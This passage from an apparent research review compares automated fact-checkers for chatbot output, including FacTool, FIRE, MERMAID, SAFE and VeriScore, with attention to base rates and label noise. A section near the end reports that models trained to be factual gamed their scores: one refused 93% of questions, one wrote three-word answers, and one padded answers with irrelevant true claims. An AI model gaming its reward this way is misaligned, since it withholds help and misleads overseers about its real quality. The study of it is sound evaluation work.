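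The samples are small. FacTool with GPT-4 caught 45 of 56 false factual claims, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its error recall runs from about 68% to 89%. That interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the claims as independent. The 56 false claims come from only 27 answers, and claims from the same answer often concern the same subject. For citations, 3 false alarms out of 33 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 24%. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a later collection for testing checkers, gave Xie and colleagues 631 usable claims, nearly three times as many as FacTool's factual answers contained.

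HumanEval's own tests determined which programs were labeled correct, and GSM-Hard's answers determined which math solutions were. Chern and colleagues labeled the factual claims, calculations and citations themselves, and they report no rate of agreement between annotators. This is unlikely to matter much for a multiplication, but it matters more for a factual claim, such as one about fortune cookies.

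Xie and colleagues reviewed 45 cases from this set in which their own checker disagreed with the labels. They found no plainly wrong labels, but judged 8 of the claims to be unclear, subjective or not claims at all, and another 8 to be debatable. The problem is common in this field. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found enough ambiguity and mislabeling in fact-checking benchmarks to build two new collections from them, one with corrected labels and one of only ambiguous cases. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) concludes from other datasets that an accuracy gap of less than five points may reflect noise in the labels.

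By that rule of thumb, FacTool's lead over the best self-check on factual claims is in doubt, since their accuracies with GPT-4 were 84.1% and 79.8%. FacTool caught 45 errors and the self-check caught 34, a wider gap that is harder to dismiss. The gaps on citations and programs are far too large for noisy labels to explain.

The tests also provide little evidence of how well FacTool extracts claims. ChatGPT extracted the test claims from the factual answers using FacTool's own prompt, so any false statement it overlooked was left out of the count of 56 and could not count as a miss. Chern and colleagues tested extraction separately, on 100 news summaries that human annotators had already split into 527 claims. Recall, measured by word overlap, was 0.83 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for GPT-4. This measure is crude, because a claim that loses a "not" still shares nearly all its words with the original.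 The summaries were also reference texts rather than rambling chatbot output.

### What happens when errors are rarer

The versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in these experiments date from March 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. A stronger judge would probably not make a mistake about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn. But stronger models also make fewer factual errors in the text that FacTool has to check, which lowers the share of flagged claims that are actually false, even if the checker stays just as good.

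Suppose a checker catches a share *r* of false claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of true ones, and that the base rate is *b*. Then

flag precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For FacTool with GPT-4 on factual answers, *r* is 45/56, or 80%, and *f* is 26/177, or 15%. At the test set's base rate of 24%, the formula gives the 63% flag precision found above. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were false, FacTool would catch about 40 of them and also flag about 140 of the 950 true claims. Only about 40 of its 180 flags would be right, so flag precision would fall to about 22%.

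A base rate of 5% is realistic. Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that when GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, an older model from Meta, answered general-knowledge questions, 5% to 10% of their claims were false. At 10%, flag precision would be 38%. Xie and colleagues also used BingCheck, which has 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, excluding claims for which annotators found no evidence either way. If its error rates stayed the same on BingCheck, FacTool would correctly flag about 34 false claims and wrongly flag about 526 true ones, a precision of 6%. More than about 15% of the claims in a text would have to be false for most of FacTool's flags to be right.

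Accuracy alone does not show this decline. In the example with 50 false claims, FacTool would still judge 85% of the claims correctly, about the same as in the published test, but a checker that passed every claim would be correct on 95%.

The flags would still save work for an editor who intends to check them by hand. The 180 flagged claims would include 40 errors, whereas 180 claims picked at random would include about 9. About 1.2% of the claims that FacTool passed would be false, compared with 5% of all the claims. Letting software delete or rewrite whatever FacTool flags is much riskier, because at these rates it would alter more than three true statements for every false one. Chern and colleagues also tried using FacTool to evaluate chatbots, which calls for the same caution because most of the errors it reported in an accurate model's output would be false alarms.

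When errors are rare, the share of FacTool's flags that are right depends mainly on its false-alarm rate, which differs between tasks. FacTool wrongly flagged only 2% of correct calculations, so if 50 in 1,000 calculations were wrong, about 72% of its flags would be right. It wrongly flagged 9% of true citations. If a newer model got 95% of its references right, the share of correct flags would fall from 98% to about 37%, even if FacTool still caught every false reference. This estimate is rough because the 9% comes from just three false alarms. But abbreviated titles and garbled author lists do not become rarer as models improve, and a checker that requires an exact match will keep flagging them.

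## FacTool and other checkers retested on the same claims

Chern and colleagues ran every checker in their comparison themselves, on answers they had collected. Other researchers later tested FacTool in two comparisons. One is *Factcheck-Bench*, the collection of labeled claims mentioned above. The other, *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gave several checkers the same three sets of claims. Both come largely from one research group in Abu Dhabi that also built FacTool's main rival, Factcheck-GPT, so the tests are independent of FacTool's developers but not of Factcheck-GPT's.

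### Choosing and labeling the claims

Factcheck-Bench contains 94 ChatGPT answers, split into 678 claims. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked through eight steps. They split each answer into claims, made each claim understandable on its own, decided whether it needed checking, collected evidence, judged whether each piece of evidence supported the claim, decided whether the claim needed correcting, corrected it, and rewrote the answer. Labels for every step help show where a checker goes wrong as well as how often. The annotators labelled 472 claims true and 159 false. They could not settle another 30, even after searching by hand, and the remaining 17 were opinions or not claims.

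The developers looked for ChatGPT answers that were likely to contain errors, so these are not typical. They began with 45 answers in which they or other users had already found errors. They added 70 answers to questions from Dolly, a set of prompts written by employees of the software company Databricks. They chose Dolly answers in which an automatic check in the style of FActScore found support for fewer than 20% of the claims. The annotators found errors in only 24 of the 55 Dolly answers that remained after some removals. The automatic check had rejected more than four-fifths of the claims in each of the 55, so it must have raised many false alarms.

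A checker can also miss errors before it searches for evidence, by filtering out sentences that contain checkable facts. When ChatGPT had to pick out such sentences, it passed over 46 of the 277 identified in the eight-step labels.

For OpenFactCheck, Wang and colleagues added FacTool's own 233 claims and 532 claims from FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers with human labels. They skipped the step of splitting text into claims and gave every checker the finished claims. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores don't reflect any errors a checker would miss because of faulty splitting. The scores on the Factcheck-Bench claims are the same as those already published with that benchmark, so for those claims the two comparisons are effectively one experiment.

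### Scores on false claims

The table gives F1 scores for detecting false claims. Perplexity.ai is a commercial chatbot that searches the web, and GPT-3.5 is the model that ChatGPT used at the time.

| Checker | Model | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool's questions | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | none | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| FActScore | GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| FacTool | Llama 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
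| FacTool | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity.ai | Sonar | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

On two of the sets, FacTool with GPT-3.5 beat the trivial strategy of flagging every claim, but on FELM it only matched that strategy. It caught 54% of FELM's false claims and wrongly flagged 38% of the true ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 58%, which is a little better than guessing but too low for the flags to help an editor much.

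Factcheck-GPT came first on all three sets, but it had the advantage of a stronger model. Its lead on Factcheck-Bench is also partly an artifact, because the published figures in this column imply different shares of false claims. That share can be calculated from a checker's error recall, flag precision and false-alarm rate. FacTool's figures (62%, 37% and 26%) imply that about 20% of the claims are false. Factcheck-GPT's (80%, 52% and 29%) imply about 28%, which is roughly the share if the 30 unsettled claims are counted as false. The benchmark has 159 false claims out of 631 settled ones, or 25%. If each checker kept its recall and false-alarm rate on those 631 claims, Factcheck-GPT would score 0.60, Perplexity.ai 0.59 and FacTool 0.52, while flagging every claim would score 0.40. Factcheck-GPT's lead over FacTool would be about half as large as the published one.

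The column for FacTool's own questions does not have this problem, so it can be compared directly with the original experiment. Chern and colleagues' published results for FacTool with ChatGPT imply an F1 of 0.59 on false claims. In the rerun, FacTool caught 47 of the 56 false claims, up from 43, but it also flagged 73 true claims, up from 47, which lowered F1 to 0.53. The drop was larger with stronger models. The original results with GPT-4 imply an F1 of 0.71, but when Xie and colleagues reran FacTool with the newer GPT-4o, it caught only 37 false claims and flagged 34 true ones, for an F1 of 0.58.

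It is not clear why FacTool did worse when other teams tested it. Google's results change over time, and so do the models that OpenAI offers under one name. Either team may also have used the version of the code that pairs claims with the wrong snippets, which would have lowered the scores. Someone installing FacTool in 2024 could not count on matching the published results.

FacTool's advantages were its speed and fairly low cost. FacTool with GPT-3.5 checked the 765 claims from its own dataset and FELM in about half an hour for $14.70, or roughly two cents per claim. Factcheck-GPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes and cost $39.90. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to engineering. FacTool checks many claims at once and its searches cost a tenth of a cent each, while Factcheck-GPT used a search service that charged 1.5 cents per search and a model that cost about twenty times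 as much as GPT-3.5.

### Why evidence against false claims is hard to find

All the checkers in the table did better on true claims than on false ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that searches for false claims tend to return unusable evidence. They did not test this, but the labels in *Factcheck-Bench* support it.

Before the annotators judged a claim, an automatic system searched for evidence and gave them five passages. This system was more thorough than FacTool's. ChatGPT wrote the queries, Google found web pages, and a ranking program picked the five passages it rated most relevant from the full text of those pages. Of the 3,305 passages, 2,057 (62%) had nothing to do with the claim. For 222 of the 661 claims that needed checking, the annotators could not reach a verdict from the five passages and had to search for themselves. This happened with 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) and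 125 of the 472 true ones (26%).

The irrelevant evidence for one claim, that land can be found on Earth, Jupiter and Mars but not on Neptune, included an online discussion in which players of the video game *Destiny* wondered how a city could exist on Neptune.

Search engines look for pages that match the query, which favors true claims. If a claim is true and reasonably well known, somebody has probably written a similar sentence, and the search will find it. A false claim connects things that are not connected in fact, so there may be no page that discusses them together. The search then returns pages that each cover only part of the claim and neither support nor refute it.

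In one example from the benchmark, ChatGPT was asked who was the oldest justice on the US Supreme Court in 1980 and named William O. Douglas, who had retired in 1975. The right answer is William J. Brennan Jr. A search for ChatGPT's claim would mostly find pages about Douglas, which probably wouldn't mention Brennan. A model could still refute the claim from Douglas's retirement date, but that takes an extra step of reasoning, and the date has to be in the retrieved passage.

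Queries that leave out the doubtful detail, as FacTool's prompt specifies, can help. For example, "Who was the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980?" could lead to Brennan. But the model that writes the query has to guess which detail is wrong. In a claim with a name, a place and a date, any of the three could be the mistake, and FacTool writes only two queries per claim.

Some falsehoods are also too odd for anyone to have refuted. The benchmark's developers give the example of whether Aristotle used a laptop. No encyclopedia gives the answer, and a reader has to infer it from when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

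As a result, at most 167 of the 3,305 passages, about 5%, clearly refuted the claim they were meant to test. ChatGPT identified 53% of these, but only 14% of the passages it labeled as refutations really were. A smaller model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another did slightly better, at 65% and 15%. Poor evidence can therefore lead a checker that relies on such judgments to flag many true claims, as well as miss false ones. In its rerun on its own questions, for example, FacTool missed only 9 false claims but wrongly flagged 73 true ones.

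The 62% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary text. The developers chose more than half of the answers because an automatic check, using a similar search, found little support for them. This method selects wrong answers, but also answers on subjects where the search works badly.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* provides more direct evidence. Replacing the search results with evidence chosen by people raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points on four sets of claims. Most of those claims came from people rather than chatbots, but the task of judging them is the same. Bad evidence was sometimes worse than none. On climate claims from social media, the larger Llama model was right 54% of the time without evidence and 35% of the time with passages retrieved from scientific abstracts. The posts used slang and hashtags, so they shared few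 words with the abstracts that could have settled the claims.

### Searching only when unsure

FIRE, the checker built by Xie and colleagues, searches one step at a time. The model reads a claim and gives a verdict if it is confident. Otherwise, it writes a search query, reads the results and makes the same choice again, until it is confident or reaches a limit on the number of searches. FacTool writes both of its queries before seeing any results, and searches even for claims the model could judge from memory.

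Xie and colleagues ran several checkers on 559 claims using GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. FacTool cost $5.16 and took 2 hours and 20 minutes. FIRE cost $0.34 and took 1 hour and 15 minutes, because the model judged many claims without searching.

The savings did not reduce accuracy. With GPT-4o, FIRE's F1 on false claims from FacTool's questions was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for FacTool using the same model. FIRE's best score on Factcheck-Bench, which Xie and colleagues also used to tune FIRE's settings, was 0.69. It reached that score with both OpenAI's o1-preview, at a cost of $146, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about $15. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.67 for 63 cents.

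FIRE with GPT-4o scored 0.63 on the version of FELM that Xie and colleagues used, which has 99 true and 85 false claims. Flagging every claim as false would score the same. Their table gives 0.44 for flagging everything, but that figure belongs to the larger version, where false claims are rarer. FIRE's balanced accuracy of 70% is better evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

Xie and colleagues also tested FIRE without search. On FacTool's questions, FIRE with GPT-4o caught about 30 of the 56 false claims that way, instead of 40 with search. On the other two sets, searching made no difference or slightly lowered the score. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to search at least twice for each Factcheck-Bench claim reduced its F1 from 0.67 to 0.64. A good model may therefore check common-knowledge claims as well from memory, and extra search results can distract it.

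To see why FIRE still failed, Xie and colleagues read through 135 claims on which it disagreed with the labels. They blamed the datasets for 44 of these and considered another 15 debatable, which left 76 failures of the checker itself. Missing or inaccurate evidence was the most common cause, but it caused only 30 of the 76, so better evidence alone would have fixed fewer than half. Faulty reasoning caused 26, and false information the model had learned in training caused 16. The other 4 needed expert knowledge.

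Letting a model search for longer does not reliably produce better evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares a single round of searching with an agent that decides when to stop and makes eight to eleven model calls per claim. In one test, the agent gathered complete evidence for 81 of 144 claims, while the single round gathered it for 108. The differences in final accuracy were too small to show which approach was better.

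### MERMAID and the remaining gap

*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), a more recent checker, also aims to reduce repeated searches. It first breaks a claim into a subject, a relation and an object. A second model then alternates between reasoning and searching Google, Wikipedia and indexes of scientific papers, for up to five steps. MERMAID stores the evidence under the names of the people and things involved. When a later claim mentions the same name, the system gives the model the stored evidence before any new search.

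The memory helps because claims from one answer usually share a subject. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, it reduced searches and other tool calls on FacTool's 233 claims from 234 to 110 and raised the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims from 0.76 to 0.81.

The next table shows F1 for both classes on the two sets where older and newer checkers can be compared. The Factcheck-Bench scores in the first two rows have the base-rate problem described earlier.

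| Checker | Model | Factcheck-Bench: false | Factcheck-Bench: true | FacTool's questions: false | FacTool's questions: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| MERMAID | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
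| MERMAID | GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

On Factcheck-Bench, FacTool's old design with GPT-4o comes within 0.03 of the best score for false claims, so most of the progress on those claims seems to come from better models. The design matters more for true claims, where MERMAID scores 0.89 and FacTool 0.82, both with GPT-4o. On FacTool's questions, the newer designs score clearly higher for both true and false claims.

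Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one checker is better than another. Cao and colleagues chose MERMAID's configuration using these same datasets, which tends to inflate its scores. For SAFE, another search-based checker, they report an F1 of 0.63 on FacTool's questions, while Xie and colleagues report 0.71 with the same model. That difference is larger than any advantage of MERMAID over FIRE.

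The gap in F1 between true and false claims is still about 0.2, partly because F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. If 24% of the claims were false, as in FacTool's set, a checker that judged 85% of true claims and 85% of false claims correctly would score 0.90 on the true ones and 0.73 on the false ones. The share of each class judged correctly is more informative. MERMAID's two F1 scores on that set imply that, with GPT-5-mini, it caught about 39 of the 56 false claims (70%) and passed about 162 of the 177 true ones (92%), so it was still less accurate on false claims.

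FacTool's original 2023 results with GPT-4 imply that it caught 45 false claims and raised 26 false alarms on the same set. If those results are accurate, MERMAID, the newer checker, caught about 6 fewer false claims and raised about 11 fewer false alarms, which gives the same F1 of 0.71. Its lower false-alarm rate is useful when errors are rare. If 5% of claims were false and both checkers' error rates stayed the same, about 30% of MERMAID's flags would be right, compared with 22% of FacTool's.

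Errors in the labels may now be lowering the scores. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 claims on which MERMAID disagreed with the labels in FacTool's set, Factcheck-Bench and BingCheck. They sided with MERMAID in 89 cases and with the label in 55, and could not decide the other 22. One of the disputed labels again concerns Justice Douglas. Factcheck-Bench counts it as false that he was still alive in 1980, but he lived until January of that year.

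This review needs some caution because MERMAID's own developers judged its disagreements with the labels, and they could see the evidence it had collected. The paper also names GPT-5-mini as the model in its main text and GPT-4o in an appendix. But if even half of the labels the developers rejected are wrong, a perfect checker would appear to make dozens of mistakes on these sets. A better model than GPT-5-mini might therefore be considerably more accurate without scoring much higher.

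Xie and colleagues concluded that the field needs harder claims, and the older checkers do struggle with them. In *DeepFact* (2026), Factcheck-GPT correctly judged only 55% of claims from long research reports, even with GPT-4.1, a newer model than the one used for its scores here.

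## SAFE and the use of search-based checkers to score models

Researchers built FActScore and SAFE to count how many claims in a text are wrong, which is mainly what a developer needs to know when comparing two chatbots. A checker can get this total right while misjudging many individual claims, so an accurate total is not enough for an editor, who needs to know which claims are wrong.

### FActScore: biographies checked against Wikipedia

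*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores each answer by the share of its facts that a chosen source supports. The source is English Wikipedia, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits lowers the score. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to label every fact. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity.ai 71.5%. The labeling cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge each fact against them.

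With ChatGPT as the judge, the automatic scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were 5 and 7 points too high. A smaller judge based on Meta's LLaMA, combined with a test of word probabilities, came within 1.4 and 0.4 points of the true scores, although ChatGPT was better at judging single facts. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes came from accepting unsupported facts, while the smaller judge's misses and false alarms roughly canceled out. Even random guessing was only about 8 points off for these two systems, because their true scores were near 50%.

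The canceling depends on the text. On Perplexity.ai's more accurate biographies, the smaller judge's score was 10 points too low.

### How SAFE works

In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, a five-step method for scoring long answers on any subject.

1. *Split.* A language model breaks each sentence into short facts, using FActScore's prompt with a brief task description added.
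2. *Make each fact self-contained.* The model replaces vague references, so that "It opened in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". FActScore can skip this step because it already knows whose Wikipedia article to consult.
3. *Test relevance.* The model discards facts that have nothing to do with the question, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower.
4. *Search.* The model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query, up to five times per fact.
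5. *Judge.* The model decides whether the results support the fact.

Each new query can build on the last one's results, but this takes many calls. *EAVer* counts as many as 13 calls for one relevant fact: two for steps 2 and 3, five to write queries, five to search and one to give a verdict.

The relevance test can also discard claims that need checking. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts containing 211 claims. The relevance test removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in an answer about how castles once looked. SAFE does not run searches on discarded claims, so errors in them do not affect the score.

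### SAFE compared with human raters

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, which freelancers had already labeled. SAFE's labels matched the freelancers' on 72% of the facts. Wei and colleagues then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct on 76 and the freelancers correct on 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per response, roughly a twentieth as much as human labeling.

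The first version of the paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that doing better than underpaid crowd workers is not the same as doing better than real fact-checkers. A later version claims only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

The freelancers' instructions may matter more than their pay, which was $15 to $25 an hour. Min and colleagues told them to use English Wikipedia, but SAFE searched Google, as did Wei and colleagues when they settled the disagreements. A freelancer who correctly found no support in Wikipedia would therefore be counted as wrong if another website confirmed the fact.

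A later experiment suggests that this difference is large. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims from biographies written by small models against web search results, and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Some of SAFE's disagreements with the freelancers probably have the same cause.

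The review of 100 disagreements also does not establish SAFE's accuracy, because nobody rechecked the facts on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed. Song and colleagues point out that all the facts came from biographies, although SAFE is meant for other subjects too.

### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

Biographies consist mostly of names, dates and events. Other answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, which SAFE's splitter turns into "facts". Song and colleagues found that it extracted "I am 1000% better" from one text and "3.2 is a number" from another. It also split one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims like these raise a model's score, while unverifiable claims lower it.

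VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state. The model extracts claims from each sentence using up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can replace pronouns. VeriScore then uses each claim itself as a Google query and reads up to ten snippets.

Three annotators compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore's win is less impressive than it sounds, because the annotators were told to favor the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce, and SAFE ran without its relevance test.

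| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it checks | All facts | Facts that pass a relevance test | Verifiable claims |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Up to five Google searches per fact | One Google search per claim |
| Score | Share supported | Share supported, combined with their number | Same as SAFE |

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence contradicts it or just fails to settle it. When annotators judged 320 claims against VeriScore's search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided. The evidence contradicted only 6% of the unsupported claims. One undecided claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era.

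Better searching might not have settled many of the undecided claims. When Song and colleagues opened the full web pages for 15 of them, the pages confirmed one. Further Google searches weakly contradicted one more. A low VeriScore mostly means that search results did not confirm what a model wrote.

### Combining accuracy with detail

A model can get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence. SAFE's score, F1@K, discourages this by also counting supported facts. If an answer contains *C* claims and *S* of them are supported, then

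P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*K* is the number of supported facts an answer needs to get full marks for detail, and an answer with no supported facts scores zero. Wei and colleagues call *R* recall, but it is unrelated to error recall.

Suppose *K* is 20. A short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a *P* of 0.90 and an *R* of 0.45, so it scores 0.60. A longer answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.80, although it contains ten unsupported claims instead of one. Someone collecting ideas might prefer the longer answer, but someone looking up a drug dose probably would not.

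The choice of *K* is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they compare, so adding a model that gives long answers with many claims can lower the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models changed the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1.

### EAVer and ElementCheck

EAVer replaces SAFE's fixed steps with a small trained model that controls the whole check. The model extracts the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges those claims without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group and writes a short note on what it found, which it can reuse for later claims. EAVer averages about 3 searches per response, compared with 107 for SAFE.

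To train it, the developers used 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that could see the correct labels.

The false support rate (FSR), EAVer's version of a miss rate, also counts unconfirmed claims that a checker marks as supported. The table gives the FSR on a test set from *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster, trained version of VeriScore, and on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels.

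| Checker | FSR on VeriFastScore's test set | FSR on FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 42% | 36% |

Training and search together reduced Qwen3-8B's FSR from 89% to 42% on one set and from 90% to 36% on the other. The untrained model had no search, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of search.

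The result on FaStFact-Bench is more convincing than the one on VeriFastScore's data. VeriScore, an imperfect checker, produced the labels in that data, so a low FSR on it partly reflects agreement with VeriScore. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer caught 64% of the unsupported claims it was scored on, up from 10% for the untrained model. Even this figure somewhat overstates EAVer's performance, because the FSR leaves out any claim that the checker fails to extract.

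SAFE accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims on both sets, even with GPT-4.1 as its model. On VeriFastScore's set, the paper lists almost exactly the same results for SAFE and FIRE, a different checker, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

EAVer uses its own confidence to decide when to search, but this confidence is only partly reliable. It was right on 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. The developers suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make searches more precise. Medium-confidence claims can be deceptively familiar. For instance, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and the ceremony in 1922.

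*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that splits only complicated sentences. It first maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. If the map is simple, a model judges the whole sentence against ten search results. If the map is complicated, the model judges each connection separately. For any connection that remains unsettled, it writes a new claim and searches again.

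In a version that did not sort sentences by complexity, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, while the share of supported sentences passed fell from 95% to 89%. Doubling the number of results from the first search, rather than adding a second, reduced the share of unsupported sentences caught to 11%. As with FIRE, extra evidence seems to help only when it addresses the point in doubt.

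With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 65% across three test sets, about the same as VeriScore. SAFE reached 54%, barely better than guessing. This comparison may be unfair to SAFE because it converts SAFE's verdicts on many small facts into a verdict on the whole sentence. ElementCheck's clearer advantage is that it needed only 21 searches per response, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

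### Training models to score well

Developers also use these checkers to train models. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used VeriScore to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trained models to leave unreliable material out of their answers. They also used VeriScore as their main measure of success, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Some of the gain may be real, but a model trained this way could also learn to write the kind of claim that VeriScore accepts.

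Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual, but could not fully reproduce any of them. On a shared test using Llama-3.1-8B, no method substantially improved on the original model. Their training runs were smaller than the published ones, in one case about a tenth as long, so the methods may work better at full scale. The scores were also easy to distort.

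The method KnowRL seemed to raise accuracy on short factual questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the measure ignored refusals, and the trained model had refused to answer 93% of the 500 questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Another method, FAITH, produced biographies about three words long. They had the highest share of supported claims of any method, but contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. The problem was visible in the F1@K scores after irrelevant claims were removed, which were 0.04 for FAITH and 0.33 for the original model.

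Padding is harder to detect, because VeriScore gives credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36% of the biographies from a model trained with FactGRPO, a method that rewards supported claims. They call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the training signal. The 36% figure is weak evidence of that, because it was the lowest share among the methods that produced full-length answers. But the reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, so longer training might have made the problem worse.

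A relevance filter is not an easy fix. The one Amatya and colleagues tried was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, much like the relevance test in SAFE.

### Ranking chatbots

Chern and colleagues used FacTool with GPT-4 to rank five chatbots on 60 prompts and treated its verdicts as the gold standard. GPT-4 came first, with 76% of its claims judged true, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, came last with 50%. Because FacTool relied on GPT-4, the model was grading its own answers. This is a particular problem for code, where GPT-4 also wrote the solutions that FacTool used for comparison.

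OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), a safety report, describes a grader with web access that extracts claims from a response and looks for errors. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers. This argument resembles the one for SAFE and has the same weakness, because the developer decided who was right. The agreement rate also does not show how many errors the grader misses or how many true claims it flags. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, complain that developers do not always fully explain how they measure the hallucination rates they publish.

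PanCanBench tests 22 models on 282 questions that patients and their families sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, check each claim in an answer. A claim counts as an error only if both models rate it incorrect.

Flagging a claim only when two judges both call it false reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each judge catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 15% of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would catch 64% of false claims, so the share missed would rise from 20% to 36%, but they would wrongly flag only about 2% of true ones. If 5% of claims were false, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 22% to 60%. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

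Zhao and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand and reported a false-alarm rate of 5.8% and a miss rate of 3.2%. Those percentages are consistent with 4 false alarms among 69 error-free responses and 1 miss among 31 responses with errors. The low miss rate is compatible with the calculation above because it applies to whole responses. A response with four errors counts as caught if the judges agree on any one of them.

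The rule also lets a model affect its own score when it is both a judge and one of the models being tested. A mistake by Gemini 2.5 Pro counted only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged it to be wrong. That model tied with GPT-4o for the lowest error rate, with errors in 6.0% of its responses. The tie suggests that self-judging doesn't fully explain the low rate, but outside judges would make the ranking more convincing.

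### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

If a checker's own error rates are known, they can be used to correct a model's score. Let *b* be the true share of false claims, *r* the checker's error recall and *s* its specificity, the share of true claims it passes. The flagged claims consist of the errors it catches and its false alarms:

flagged rate = *rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives

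*b* = (flagged rate + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In FacTool's original test on factual answers, *r* was 0.804 and *s* was 0.853. If FacTool flags 18% of a model's claims, then

*b* = (0.18 + 0.853 − 1) / (0.804 + 0.853 − 1) = 0.033 / 0.657 = 5%

The uncorrected figure would make the model look more than three times as error-prone as it is.

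The denominator is also the factor by which a checker shrinks the differences between models. With these rates, a real difference of 10 points appears as 6.6. If the same rates applied to all of FacTool's chatbot ranking, correcting for them would change GPT-4's share of false claims from 24% to about 15%, and Vicuna's from 50% to about 53%. The order would stay the same, but the gap would grow from about 25 points to 38. This is only an illustration, because FacTool's error rates differ between tasks.

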